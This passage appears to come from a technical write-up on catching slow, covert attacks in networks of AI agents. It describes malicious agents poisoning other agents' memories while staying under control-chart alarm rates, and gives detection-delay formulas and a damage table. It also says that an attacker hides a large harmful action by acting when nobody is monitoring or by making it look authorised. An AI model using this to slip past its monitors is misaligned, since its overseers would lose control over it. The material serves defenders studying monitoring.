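Helm and colleagues proved that, with enough malicious agents, a slow attack can shift the group's behaviour by any amount up to a ceiling while barely raising the alarm rate. The proof assumes that the monitored number has a stable distribution in normal operation. This was not true in their own simulations, but they expect the result to hold under weaker conditions. They also conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch all malicious drift, but they have shown this only for the two kinds of control chart.

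Larger simulations, which replaced the language models with a simple rule, gave mixed results. In one network of 100,000 agents, 100 malicious ones planted their phrase in the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in clean runs. With a smaller set of questions, a single malicious agent reached every other agent, but in networks of 1,000 agents or more the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80%. None of the attackers adapted to the monitor, and one that did might have raised fewer alarms.

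Defenders can reduce the risk by keeping an old reference alongside the moving one and having someone review how much the two differ. This replaces constant false alarms with an occasional review, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the change was legitimate.

### What invisibility costs the attacker

An attacker who stays invisible by making small changes usually needs more time to do damage. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) defines a covert attacker as one whose average detection delay is of the same order as the time between false alarms. By the time the monitor detects such an attacker, it has probably also raised false alarms, so the real alarm looks like another false one. An attacker must make smaller changes to stay covert when the defender tolerates fewer false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence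 of a Covert Adversary* (2025) measures the damage as the size of the change multiplied by the average detection delay.

The exact formulas for a continuously updated cumulative sum show how this works. If the attack shifts the average by d standard deviations per unit of time and the alarm threshold is h, then

time between false alarms = (2/d²)(e^h − h − 1)

average delay = (2/d²)(h − 1 + e^(−h))

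The next table sets the time between false alarms at 10,000 and assumes the defender has tuned the monitor to the size of the change.

| Size of the change (d) | Average delay | Total damage (d × delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 2,556 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

A patient attacker can do about five times as much damage as a blatant one before being detected, but takes about 170 times as long. Once the attack is small enough, further caution also reduces the total damage. The defender therefore gains most when speed matters to the attacker, or when regular changes such as new passwords and new model versions cut the attack short.

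The calculation also assumes that the attacker can divide the harm into small pieces. A thief can take a little money from each of thousands of transactions, but an attacker who wants an agent to delete a company's database needs one large, unusual action. The attacker can hide that action only by acting when nobody is monitoring or by making it look like a deletion the company would have ordered anyway.
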